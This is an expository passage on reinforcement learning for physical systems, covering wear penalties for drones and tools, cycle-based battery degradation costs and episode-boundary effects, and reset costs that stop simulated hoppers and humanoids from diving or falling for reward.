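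Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone. An earlier learned controller drew an average of 22.87 amps in flight, while ten policies trained with CAPS averaged 4.86 amps, a reduction of 79%. The average error in following the pilot's commands rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second. A conventional controller with no learning drew 8.07 amps with an error of 5.01, so flying more accurately than the CAPS policies did not require nearly as much current as the earlier learned controller drew. That controller had also trained on a more complicated reward, so the penalties were not the only difference. Mysore and colleagues also claim less wear on the motors, but report no measurement of it.

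Later work has tried to make actions smoother without losing accuracy. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the penalty on changes between consecutive steps. They prove that it also limits differences between the actions in states that can lead to the same next state, because it pulls each of those actions towards the same following action. Their method, CATS, increases the penalty gradually during training so that the agent can learn the task first.

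In the simulated Hopper with PPO, CATS reduced the oscillation score from 1.162 to 0.222. The mean return rose from 2,658 to 3,002, but this difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Ahn, Lee and colleagues give mechanical wear as one reason to reduce oscillation. They also cite earlier studies in which adding a penalty to the reward made oscillation worse when rewards were sparse.

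Strong smoothing can still interfere with a task. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a robot policy trained with weak CAPS penalties succeeded in 96.0% of 150 starting layouts of a task called Square. With strong penalties, success fell to 73.3%.

The Hopper result differs from the invented example, where the rough gait earned more reward per episode, so the agent had a reason to choose it. If a much smoother policy earns at least as much reward, the agent gains nothing by moving roughly. The jerky movements then come from imperfect learning, and extending the return past the episode would not necessarily remove them.

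### Whether episodes cause the wear

The Open Ant shows that a robot can wear out even when its task has no episode boundaries. Its reward left out damage, its algorithms discounted future reward heavily, and some of its parts were too weak. Any of these could explain wear in a continuing task.

Random exploration also damages robots before they have learned anything. SAC normally begins with random actions, and Lupu and colleagues shortened this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly to protect the hardware. These movements would be the same whether the robot was maximizing an episodic return, a discounted return or an average reward. Stronger parts can make them harmless, and Lupu and colleagues chose large motors for the standard robot.

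The effect of an incomplete reward is easier to isolate. *Olaf* (2025) describes a robot version of an animated character, whose neck motor tends to overheat, and compares policies trained with and without a reward term for temperature. Under the policy trained without the term, the motor reached 100°C within 40 seconds, and the experimenters stopped the test to prevent damage. The policy trained with the term reduced its torque well before the motor reached its temperature limit. The temperature rose much more slowly, and the neck followed its intended movements only slightly less accurately. The comparison shows that a missing reward term can put hardware at risk within seconds, although overheating is not the same as gradual wear.

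Short episodes do not always lead to breakdowns. In *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm to return and smash balls, using more than 15,000 episodes of about one second each for each task. The reward had no term for safety or smoothness, and in the smashing task it increased with the speed of the ball. The discount factor of 0.9999 gave an effective horizon of 100 seconds, so the end of the episode, rather than discounting, cut off later costs.

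Air-filled artificial muscles, which absorb shocks, moved the arm. Büchler and colleagues limited the muscles' pressure so that the joints could not move too far. During training, the real arm swung at simulated balls for just over 14 hours per task, including the time to return to its starting position. Training ended because the algorithm had converged, not because the hardware failed. Büchler and colleagues expect the same commands to damage or severely wear a conventional motor-driven arm of that size. They did not measure wear on the muscles, so the arm may still have deteriorated.

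None of these experiments isolates the effect of the episode boundary. That would require identical robots with the same reward and exploration, where only some of the agents had a return that continued past the end of each episode. The reward would also have to include the cost of repairs, because otherwise neither group would have much reason to avoid them.

Such a test would also take about 20,000 hours of robot time to collect 20 failures in each group, at ROBEL's rate of about one broken motor per 500 hours. Ten robots in each group, running day and night, would need about six weeks. A continuing agent taking ten steps a second would need a discount factor of γ ≈ 0.99999994 for an effective horizon of 500 hours. Each robot would need a new motor only about once every three weeks, so its agent would have very few repairs to learn from.

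## Charging the agent for damage to tools and batteries

A designer can penalize an agent for wear as it happens, without extending the return to include the day a part breaks. The penalty of 3 per episode for the rough gait is an example. It arrives in the same episode as the rough steps, so the episode boundary doesn't exclude it and discounting doesn't make it negligible. But the designer has to know how much of the part's life each episode uses up, which requires a model of the damage.

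### Adding up fatigue

Parts under changing loads fail from fatigue after many load cycles, and they survive fewer cycles when the loads are heavier. Miner's rule estimates the share of a part's life that it has used so far:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles the part has gone through at one load level, and N₁ is the number it would survive at that level alone. Suppose a tool can survive 10,000 light cycles or 1,000 heavy ones. After 1,000 light cycles and 500 heavy ones, it has used 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 of its life. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

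This sum doesn't depend on the order of the loads, so an episode adds the same damage whether the tool is new or nearly worn out. If each episode adds 0.002 to D and a new tool costs 300, a charge of 0.6 per episode adds up to the full price after 500 episodes. Real materials follow the rule only approximately.

The number of cycles N that a part can survive often falls as a power of the stress, N = a × stress⁻ᵇ, where a and b depend on the material. If b is 5, halving the stress lets the part survive 32 times as many cycles. So a small change in how a robot uses a tool can make the tool last much longer.

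### Robots that learned to spare their tools

In *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025), Wu, Kuo and colleagues used Miner's rule to train a robot arm. After each simulated episode, their software used finite element analysis to divide the tool into small elements and calculate how the stress in each one had changed over time. It then broke each element's stress history into cycles and computed the damage D. The element with the most damage determined the tool's remaining life, 1/D − 1, the number of further episodes of the same kind that the tool should survive. An episode that uses 0.002 of a new tool's life leaves 499 more.

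The agent received a reward for completing the task and a second one for remaining life η:

life reward = (η − η_low) / (η_high − η_low)

Nobody knows the range of η before training, so Wu and colleagues set its bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 500 successful episodes. After each episode, the bounds moved a fifth of the way towards their new values, which kept the reward from changing abruptly. The agent got no life reward for failed episodes, because it could otherwise have earned the reward by barely touching anything and so preserving the tool.

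The stress analysis runs only after the episode, so the life reward is not available until the last step. During training, the software also added this reward to every earlier step, multiplied by 0.95 for each step back. Over a 20-step episode, the total is about 13 times the life reward. How much tool life counts relative to the task therefore depends on several settings unrelated to the price of a tool.

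In one task, the arm pushed a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet to a target, using one of four tools with different shapes. In simulation, the tools lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long with agents given the life reward as with agents trained on the task alone, and both kinds of agent moved the cylinder about equally accurately. (The paper's introduction gives 12.54 as the largest gain, but its abstract and results give 8.01.) In the other task, the arm pressed a door handle and pulled the door open to 30 degrees. Two tools lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long, and every attempt still succeeded.

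Wu and colleagues also trained agents to minimise the torque at the end of the arm, a simpler proxy for damage. This helped with some tools but did poorly with the second, because the contact points that required little torque put high stress on a weak part of the tool.

For the physical tests, they 3D-printed two of the tools, cut small notches in them so they would break sooner, and repeated each task until the tool failed. The table gives the mean number of successful uses over three trials. Entries marked "over" come from tests that the team stopped before the tool broke.

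| Task and tool | Trained on the task alone | With the life reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an object, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Moving an object, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
| Opening a door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Opening a door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

The gains on the robot range from 1.6 times to more than 3 times, but they are not directly comparable with the simulated gains, which are averages of 1/D − 1 over 100 trials. This average gives a lot of weight to the trials with the least damage. If half of a policy's episodes use 0.001 of a tool's life and the other half use 0.01, its mean remaining life is 549 episodes, but the tool will break after about 182. A policy that always uses 0.004 has a lower mean, 249, but its tool lasts longer, 250 episodes. The life reward has the same bias, and penalizing D directly would avoid it.

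The agent in these experiments does not observe how worn its tool is, so it cannot switch to another part when one weakens. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (Jha, Weber and colleagues, 2020) had included wear in the state for a simulated motor, whose shaft wore down in proportion to its speed. At full voltage, the shaft reached its failure limit after 3.4 seconds, and the aim was to make it last 9 seconds. At every step, the software predicted the shaft's remaining life by assuming that the present voltage would continue until failure. The agent received this prediction along with the motor's current and speed, and it lost reward according to the squared gap between the predicted and desired remaining life. After about 1,500 practice runs, it had learned to make the shaft last roughly 9 seconds.

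The discount factor was 0.95 and each step took 0.01 seconds, so the effective horizon was only 0.2 seconds. The agent could still account for a failure several seconds away because the prediction affected its reward immediately. The penalty also applied if the shaft was going to outlast the target, so the agent had a reason to use up the shaft on schedule.

### Why battery wear depends on whole cycles

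Charging and discharging a battery also causes fatigue, and one deep cycle can do more damage than several shallow ones that move the same total energy. Engineers use rainflow counting, the method Wu and colleagues applied to stress, to find the cycles in an irregular record of charge. It separates small swings from the larger ones that contain them.

Suppose a battery's charge rises from 0.2 of its capacity to 0.6, dips to 0.5 and then rises to 0.9. Rainflow counting treats the dip and the recovery to 0.6 as a full cycle of depth 0.1, and the overall rise from 0.2 to 0.9 as a half cycle of depth 0.7. If the penalty for each half cycle is its depth squared, and a full cycle counts as two half cycles, the total penalty is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.51. Counting the three movements separately would give 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.33, because the dip would split the long rise in two.

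The cost of charging a little more therefore depends on where the current half cycle began. If the agent's state contains only the present charge, two situations with different costs can look the same. Kwon and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle-based Degradation Cost*, added the last three turning points to the state, meaning the charge levels at which the battery last switched between charging and discharging. The agent then pays at each step for the increase in the cost of the current half cycle:

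cost of a step = Φ(|c + b − p|) − Φ(|c − p|)

Here c is the present charge, b is the change in this step, p is the turning point where the half cycle began, and Φ(d) is the cost of a half cycle of depth d.

If the cost is the depth squared, the first rise in the example costs 0.16, and the dip and the recovery cost 0.01 each. At 0.6, the small cycle is complete, and p returns from 0.5 to 0.2. The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 then costs 0.7² − 0.4² = 0.33, so the total is 0.51, which equals the rainflow cost. Kwon and Zhu prove that the two costs are equal in general, assuming that the last three turning points are enough to identify every cycle.

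That premise can fail when small cycles are nested in larger ones within a still larger swing. If the battery's charge goes from 0.1 to 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and finally 0.9, the rainflow cost is 1.22. An agent that stores only three turning points no longer has the 0.1 and the 0.8 by the last rise, so it is assigned a cost of 1.18. Storing every turning point of the unfinished cycles removes the error.

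The sum is also exact only if a half cycle of zero depth costs nothing. Kwon and Zhu use the cost αe^(βd), which equals α at zero depth. The subtraction cancels this α, so the program has to add it back at each turning point. Leaving it out can change which behaviour the agent prefers. With their β of 1.3, one half cycle of depth 0.8 costs 2.83α and two of depth 0.4 cost 3.36α, so the single deep one is cheaper. Without the added α, the per-step costs sum to 1.83α and 1.36α, so the two shallow ones are cheaper.

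Kwon and Zhu tested their method on a simulated 200-kilowatt-hour battery with real electricity prices. The battery also had to follow a frequency regulation signal, a rapidly changing request from the grid operator to absorb or supply power. They compared their agent with one that paid a flat rate for each unit of energy moved, based on the average wear in a recent run. The agent with turning points earned more total reward on 44 of 60 test days, and on 49 of 60 when Kwon and Zhu doubled the cost of wear. Most of the improvement came from lower wear rather than better trading.

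### Sharing wear between two batteries

In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides how to split each request from the grid between two batteries. Together the batteries must meet as much of the request as they physically can, so the agent cannot reduce wear by doing less work. Its reward is the negative of the per-step cost of the current half cycle. The software keeps a list of turning points so it can return to an earlier one when a small cycle closes.

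Srinivasa and colleagues compared the learned policy with two simple rules. The proportional rule splits each request according to battery capacity, and the greedy rule picks the split with the best immediate reward. They ran all three for 100,000 steps on an artificial signal with four possible values, and then on a signal recorded from the grid in 2013. The recording has 109,846 samples taken ten seconds apart, or nearly 13 days. They treated it as one unbroken episode so that no reset would cut a cycle short. They used the same recording for training and for the final comparison.

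The table shows the combined damage to both batteries, which Srinivasa and colleagues calculated afterwards from the complete charge record. The two signals produced very different amounts of damage, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Signal and battery capacities | Proportional | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 3 and 5 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Artificial, 50 and 50 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
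| Recorded, 5 and 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0073 | 0.0073 |
| Recorded, 10 and 10 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 0.0096 |
| Recorded, 50 and 50 | 0.0172 | 0.0108 | 0.0093 |
| Recorded, 100 and 100 | 0.0151 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 |

Srinivasa and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their claim that the learned policy consistently beats both rules. On the recorded signal, the learned policy matched the greedy rule exactly in 4 of the 11 pairs of capacities and did slightly more damage in one. Its advantage was clearest with large batteries. At capacities of 100 and 100, it did 22% less damage than the greedy rule, which itself did 42% less than the proportional rule.

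Higher reward did not always mean less damage. With capacities of 3 and 5 on the artificial signal, the learned policy earned the highest reward of the three policies but caused the most damage. On the same signal, the greedy rule earned more reward than the proportional rule in all nine pairs of capacities but caused more damage in seven of them. Srinivasa and colleagues describe the reward as a proxy and used a different formula to measure the final damage.

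### Two mistakes at midnight

Designers often score a battery one day at a time, as Kwon and Zhu did in training. This can cause errors at midnight even when the formula for wear is correct.

Suppose a battery discharges from 0.9 to 0.1 overnight and passes 0.5 at midnight. If the penalty is the square of the depth, the agent should receive a penalty of 0.64 for this half cycle of 0.8. If the software starts a new record each day, it counts two half cycles of 0.4 and gives a penalty of 0.16 for each, or 0.32 in total. The battery wears just as much, but an agent that trains on these penalties can halve its total by timing deep discharges to straddle midnight.

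Shorter records make the error larger. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) criticises earlier models that measured cycle depth separately within each control interval. If eight such intervals split the same discharge into equal steps of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.08. With a cost such as αe^(βd), which includes a fixed amount per half cycle, cutting the record can instead make the penalty too high.

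The remedy is to carry the turning point over to the next day. The first day's penalty is still 0.16, but the second day's is 0.8² − 0.4² = 0.48, which gives the correct total of 0.64. *Assessing Modeling Fidelity for Long-Term Battery Energy Storage Planning* (Butt and Li, 2026) likewise carries unfinished cycles from one update of the battery's health to the next in a 20-year simulation, and clears them only when the battery is replaced.

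Even correct accounting does not fully remove the incentive. If the first day's return stops at midnight, the agent can start a deep discharge that day for a small penalty and leave the more heavily penalized half to the next day. The value of the final state must reflect both the remaining charge and the turning point.

The other mistake is to give unsold energy no value in the day's return. Suppose the agent holds one unit of energy just before midnight, when the price is 30, and the price will be 80 the next morning. The agent will sell at 30, and the owner will earn 50 less than if it had waited.

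Jiang and Powell (2014), in *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage*, discuss this forced "sell-off" in policies they trained on New York electricity prices. They suggest calculating what each level of charge is worth at the start of a day, assigning those values to the charge left at the end of the day, and solving the problem again, repeating the process until the policy stops changing. In an informal test, the battery no longer emptied itself at the end of the day. Like bootstrapping at a time limit, this method accounts for value that comes after the cutoff. They also suggest ending the day when the battery would normally be empty, such as just after a period of high prices, so that a forced sale does little harm.

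A designer can instead require a certain charge at the end, but a fixed rule can distort the agent's other decisions. In *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025), an agent traded for 24 hours and paid a penalty if it missed a target for its final charge. The large penalty dominated the agent's value estimates, and the agent gave too little weight to another part of its reward. Butt and Li found a related problem when they shortened their simulation to 12 representative days. Requiring each day to end with the charge it began with changed how much energy the battery held before and after a critical shortage. When they included the day with the largest energy deficit, the simulation greatly overstated the shortage.

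### When the damage model is wrong

All these charges rely on a damage model, and the agent's behaviour will reflect what the model omits as much as what it gets right. Kwon and Zhu charge the agent only for cycles, as do Srinivasa and colleagues. A battery also loses capacity while it sits unused, which engineers call calendar ageing, and it loses more when it is nearly full. By the formula Butt and Li use for a common type of lithium battery, a new battery at 25°C loses about 4.3% of its capacity in a year at half charge and 6.8% at full charge. An agent penalised only for cycles has no reason to avoid keeping the battery full for weeks.

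In Butt and Li's 20-year simulation, the battery needed replacing in years 9 and 18, and the whole system cost $111 million. When they left out calendar ageing, the battery never needed replacing and the estimated cost fell by 35%.

Their formula also departs from Miner's rule, which assumes that the same use always adds the same damage. Calendar loss grows with the square root of time, so a battery kept at half charge loses 4.3% in its first year and only 1.8% in its second. The correct penalty for a day's ageing therefore depends on the battery's past, and an agent can anticipate it only if the state includes the battery's age or health.

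A carefully fitted simple model can still work well. Butt and Li replaced their detailed formulas with a straight-line model fitted to the same battery. It predicted both battery replacements in the right years, and its total cost was within 0.2% of the detailed result. But its estimate of the energy the system failed to deliver was 32% too low, so an agent trained on it would be charged about the right amount for batteries but would underestimate the risk of running short of energy.

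Engineers can measure a battery's remaining capacity, but there is no comparable measurement for the tools in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The stress inside a tool is available only in simulation, so their robot could not update its policy from the wear on the real tool. Jha and colleagues assumed that they knew how fast the shaft would wear. A fatigue model can also leave out the cause of a failure, such as the missing screw that may have broken the Open Ant's leg.

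## A hopper that falls on purpose when resets are free

Penalizing an agent for each fall is simpler than penalizing it for wear, because the software already has to detect falls to reset the robot. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated hopper whose score kept accumulating after each fall and reset. With no penalty for resets, it learned to dive forward and fall repeatedly, because each reset stood it up again without lowering its score.

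### Three changes to soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the algorithms used on the Open Ant, trains a policy, called the actor, and a critic. The critic estimates the action value Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. SAC also adds a bonus for unpredictable actions to encourage exploration, and a weight called the temperature sets its size. Farrahi and Mahmood made three changes to turn SAC into a continuing algorithm.

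Like Wan and colleagues, they recorded a fall as a transition to the state where the robot is standing again, so the algorithm bootstraps from the value of that state. They recorded no such transition for time-based resets.

They also added a running estimate of the average reward, r̄, which starts at zero and moves slightly towards each new reward r:

r̄ ← 0.9997 r̄ + 0.0003 r

Finally, they subtracted this estimate from the reward in the critic's target:

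y = r − r̄ + γ [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here a′ is the action the policy picks in the next state s′, and α is the temperature. The term −α log π(a′|s′) is the bonus, which is larger for actions the policy was less likely to pick.

The subtraction keeps the value estimates small. Without it, if a robot receives a reward of about 3 per step, every state has a value of about 300 at γ = 0.99 and about 3,000 at γ = 0.999, and the critic has to learn small differences between these large numbers. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best in an endless task, but it could in an episodic task, because it would change how much the agent loses by ending an episode early.

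Continuing SAC still discounts future rewards, with γ = 0.99 by default. In Farrahi and Mahmood's tests, it was less sensitive to γ than episodic SAC, particularly for values of γ close to 1.

### Why the hopper dives

Farrahi and Mahmood ran both versions on the Hopper for a million steps. In most runs, continuing SAC got a higher average reward than episodic SAC. But its return between resets stayed below 1,000, which is about what a hopper can get by standing still until the time limit. The agent had found that diving moves it forward faster than hopping.

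In the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation, the robot earns a constant reward of 1 for each step without a fall, plus its forward speed in metres per second. It counts as fallen if its torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, so a reset can come before it hits the ground. When the score continues past the reset, a fall directly loses the robot only that step's reward of 1, so the original reward works like a reset penalty of 1.

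The hopper loses far more by falling in the episodic version, because it forfeits all later reward. If it would have kept earning 3 per step, the loss is about 300 at γ = 0.99. *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for teaching simulated characters to imitate example movements, uses the same effect to discourage falls. An episode boundary can therefore discourage damage as well as hide it. In the photo finish, the hopper dived just before the time limit, when it had almost no reward left to lose.

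The reward affects how strongly termination discourages falls. If an agent expects its total reward for the rest of the episode to be negative, it does better by falling early. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step without a fall, and the agent performed best with a bonus of 1. They report that agents learn to fall forward when the bonus is too small and to stand still when it is too large.

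### The break-even reset cost

Suppose a dive lasts L steps, earns d per step and ends in a reset that costs C. Hopping earns h per step and never leads to a fall. Each dive earns Ld − C over L steps, so repeated diving has an average reward of d − C/L. It beats hopping if

d − C/L > h, or equivalently C < L(d − h)

The right-hand side is the extra reward from one dive compared with hopping for the same number of steps.

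In an invented example, a dive lasts 40 steps and earns a reward of 3 per step, while hopping earns 2 per step. The break-even reset cost is 40 × (3 − 2) = 40.

| Reset cost | Diving, reward per step | Hopping, reward per step | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Diving |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.00 | Diving |
| 40 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Equal |
| 500 | −9.50 | 2.00 | Hopping |

Discounting raises the break-even penalty, because the extra reward comes during the dive and the penalty comes only at the end. At γ = 0.99, an agent about to start a dive would break even at a penalty of about 49.

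The formula also assumes that a reset takes no time. If it takes k steps during which the robot earns nothing, diving is the better choice only if C < L(d − h) − kh. In the example, any reset longer than 20 steps makes diving worse even when C is zero. A Hopper step lasts 0.008 seconds, so 20 steps take 0.16 seconds, which is less time than anyone needs to pick up a real robot. An agent that lost reward while it waited would have a strong incentive to stay upright. Instant resets in a simulator remove that incentive, and so does pausing the run while someone frees the robot, as the Open Ant's experimenters did.

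*RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024), a version of SAC for average reward, uses a more general form of the same trade-off. The agent maximises its average reward minus a reset cost times the frequency of resets, which is 1/L for repeated diving. The designer sets a limit on how often resets may occur, and the algorithm adjusts the reset cost during training to enforce that limit.

### A charge of 500 per fall

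Farrahi and Mahmood attribute the diving to a faulty reward function. They removed the constant reward of 1, which adds almost the same amount to the average reward of hopping and diving because both earn it on nearly every step. They then added a penalty of 500 for each fall. With that penalty, a 40-step dive would have to be 12.5 metres per second faster than hopping to earn as much reward.

With the new reward, continuing SAC performed as well as episodic SAC on the Hopper, even when Farrahi and Mahmood scored both with the original reward. They also removed the constant reward for three other simulated robots and set a penalty of 100 per fall for Walker2d and 50 per fall for Ant and Humanoid. Continuing SAC again performed about as well as episodic SAC. It also did so on tasks from another collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, without any change to the rewards.

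Zhang and Ross (2021) introduced the reset cost in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*. They set it at 100 per fall and found that the exact amount made little difference. Hisaki and Ono found that the amount did matter with their own algorithm. They tried fixed costs of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the Ant, and 10 worked best.

The break-even formula cannot settle this disagreement because it compares finished policies. Once the penalty for falling is high enough to make diving worse than hopping, raising it further does not change which is better. But an agent that is still learning falls often, and a very large penalty may teach it to avoid moving.

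A charge of 500 is also not an estimate of damage. If each fall in the invented example did 20 units of real damage, diving would be the better choice, and the charge would wrongly prevent it. The charge makes the agent hop, as the designers wanted, but it doesn't show that hopping is better once repairs are included.

### Removing the fall reset as well

Farrahi and Mahmood kept state-based resets in all these experiments. They thought learning to stand up after a fall was too difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the existing rewards. Wan and colleagues note that the Hopper cannot stand up again after it falls.

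If a fall doesn't end the episode, an agent may also find another way to move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated walker whose designers removed the rule that ended an episode when its body dropped too low. They were looking for gaits that differed in how long each foot touched the ground. The walker immediately fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

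The effect also depends on the robot's body. In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) trained controllers for 100 simulated bodies that an evolutionary algorithm had designed in earlier work. They compared three rules, which ended an episode when the torso fell below 20% of its starting height, when it fell below 50%, or only for reasons other than a fall. Without fall resets, bodies evolved for speed on flat ground earned 45% less reward per step than under the 20% rule, while bodies evolved for walking on rough terrain earned 16% less.

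The bodies' rankings under the 50% rule and without fall resets correlated at 0.21. Qiu and colleagues estimate that the correlation would have been about 0.89 if the rankings had differed only because of random variation between runs. Someone who chooses a robot design by training it with free resets may therefore pick one that does poorly when nobody is there to stand it up.

### A robot arm that stops exploring

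Farrahi and Mahmood also removed time-based resets from Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. In the standard task, the arm and the target both reset every 50 steps.

They first had to change the task. In their version, the target moves only after the fingertip has reached it and almost stopped. The usual reward increases as the fingertip gets closer to the target. With a moving target, that would have encouraged the agent to hover nearby without completing a reach, because success would move the target further away. They replaced it with a reward of 100 for each successful reach. They also limited how far the base joint could turn, as on a real arm.

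Farrahi and Mahmood trained continuing SAC for a million steps in ten runs with time-based resets of the arm and ten without. Without resets, most runs either failed or learned much more slowly. The arm often stayed still or got stuck at the limit of its base joint, and during the first 200,000 steps it visited a much narrower range of states.

With resets, the simulator freed a stuck arm every 50 steps without penalizing the agent. That is 20,000 resets in a million steps. If each reset took five seconds on a physical arm, they would add about 28 hours.

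To find out why the arm stopped exploring, Farrahi and Mahmood tested the two parts of SAC's policy objective separately. In one set of runs, they removed the bonus for unpredictable actions, so the policy followed only the critic. When they replaced the critic with a new random one at every step, the arm kept reaching targets. With a fixed random critic, it earned no reward in the second half of the run, and with a critic that learned normally, it earned no reward for most of the run.

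In other runs, they kept only the bonus. The arm still reached targets at every setting they tried, and usually did better than with the full objective, so the bonus alone did not cause the poor exploration. In the abstract in the published proceedings, Farrahi and Mahmood attribute it to a critic that changes too slowly.

They suspected that the critic also gave some actions much higher values than others, so that the policy kept repeating them. An arm could then push against its joint limit for a long time.

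### Restoring exploration without resets

Farrahi and Mahmood tested several remedies on Reacher and on a version of the Ant that walks between two long walls. Without time-based resets, this Ant often came to rest against a wall, although the simulator still reset it whenever it rolled onto its back.

- Penalising large actions did not restore the lost performance on either task. Farrahi and Mahmood tried putting the penalty in the reward and in the policy objective.
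- Periodically replacing the actor and critic with freshly initialised networks recovered only part of the loss.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the critic's neural network, recovered the loss on both tasks. This fits the idea that the critic's values were too uneven, but normalisation can affect learning in other ways too.
- An adaptive temperature also recovered the loss on both tasks. The algorithm compares the average reward over the last 100 steps with that of the 100 steps before. If it has not risen, the algorithm switches to a fixed temperature of 0.02 to make the actions more varied.

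Combining layer normalisation with the adaptive temperature worked well on Reacher, the walled Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper and Walker2d, every method tested learned without time-based resets, perhaps because the agent was still reset after each fall. On five further tasks with infrequent or simple rewards, continuing SAC learned without time-based resets or any remedy, but adding only the adaptive temperature made it fail on two of them.

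The physical test used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, with a camera on its end. The arm pointed at a monitor to move a ring on the screen, and used the ring to keep a falling ball above a line. The agent received a reward of 1 for each step the ball was above the line and -10 for each step it was below.

The arm learned the task without resets using the adaptive temperature, at the same setting of 0.02 that had worked in simulation. The combined method failed to learn. Layer normalisation alone triggered emergency stops early in every one of several attempts. Farrahi and Mahmood show only one run of each experiment, so the success could be partly due to chance. The emergency stops are harder to attribute to chance because they recurred, and the simulated results gave no sign of them.

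## Standard algorithms on twenty-one continuing tasks

Farrahi and Mahmood studied only SAC, so their results could reflect a weakness of that algorithm. Wan and colleagues ran five standard algorithms on 21 tasks in which rewards after a reset still count. SAC, PPO, TD3 and DDPG (an older relative of TD3) controlled simulated robots in 15 tasks, and SAC, PPO and DQN played six Atari games. Each algorithm ran ten times on each of its tasks, for 3 million steps per run on the robot tasks and 5 million on the games. All five algorithms discount future rewards, but the study scored them by average reward per step.

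In five of the robot tasks, the simulator never resets the robot. In five others, the simulator resets the robot whenever it falls or flips over. The last five use those same robots but let the agent decide when to reset. The Atari games restart when the player loses all its lives.

### What rare resets contribute

For the tasks without resets, Wan and colleagues chose robots that can in principle recover from any position. They gave the Ant's legs a wider range of movement, for example, so that it could right itself. Even so, none of the four algorithms reliably learned to make the Ant walk, the snake-like Swimmer swim or the Humanoid stand up from lying down. All four algorithms usually learned to push an object to a target. On Reacher, TD3 and SAC succeeded in most runs, but PPO mostly failed, and DDPG's performance collapsed in half of its runs after it had learned the task.

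The simulator then reset the robot at random, with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per step, and the results given here are for whichever probability worked best. SAC's reward above that of a random policy rose by 150% on the Ant, 201% on the Humanoid and 1,384% on the Swimmer. The largest percentages partly reflect how little SAC had learned without resets. On Reacher and the pushing task, this measure changed by about 5% or less.

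SAC succeeded on Reacher without resets, whereas the arm in Farrahi and Mahmood's experiments got stuck. Their agent earned a reward only for a completed reach, and they had limited its base joint. Wan and colleagues kept the usual reward for closeness to the target and moved the target every 50 steps whether or not the arm had reached it. Both differences probably made it easier to keep learning.

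The Humanoid's reward depends mainly on the height of its torso, and a DDPG agent spent long periods stuck near one low position. Random resets helped by moving it elsewhere.

The Swimmer had the opposite problem: it explored too much. In one run with TD3, the angle of its front segment drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, in the first million steps. The robot's shape is the same after each turn, but the neural network receives a number it has not been trained on. A reset brings the angle back near zero. When Wan and colleagues instead converted every angle to its equivalent within a single turn, rewards rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC. This change to the agent's input provided much of the benefit of resets and would require no extra resources on a physical robot.

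### More reward and more falls

Wan and colleagues trained each algorithm on two versions of each task in which the simulator resets the robot after a fall. In the continuing version, a reset carried a penalty of 10 and later rewards still counted. In the episodic version, the return ended at the reset. They then tested both policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing version. The table shows the results for SAC.

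| Robot | Reward per step, continuing | Reward per step, episodic | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Ant | 7.22 | 4.75 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52.3 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid | 8.01 | 6.16 | 163.5 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91.1 | 23.9 |

Across all four algorithms, continuing training gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons and more resets in 13. On Atari, it gave the higher reward in 17 of 18 comparisons and more resets in 15. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

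The trade-off is clearest in the Humanoid task. An episodic agent that falls loses all later reward, so it learns to stay upright. The continuing agent loses only 10, and it moves aggressively enough to fall more than a hundred times as often. If the reported rewards include this penalty, as they appear to, the continuing agent earned about 124 more units of reward for each extra reset, before the penalty. The episodic policy would then be better only if the penalty exceeded 124.

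### Raising the reset cost

The Humanoid could fall far less often and still earn about the same reward. Wan and colleagues retrained the continuing agents with reset costs of 1 and 100. With SAC, the higher cost cut the Humanoid's resets from 215.3 to 2.2 per 10,000 steps, while its reward per step, excluding the reset cost, barely changed. Results varied for other combinations of algorithm and task.

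| Algorithm and robot | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215.3 | 2.2 |
| TD3, Humanoid | 6.21 | 7.78 | 274.6 | 5.5 |
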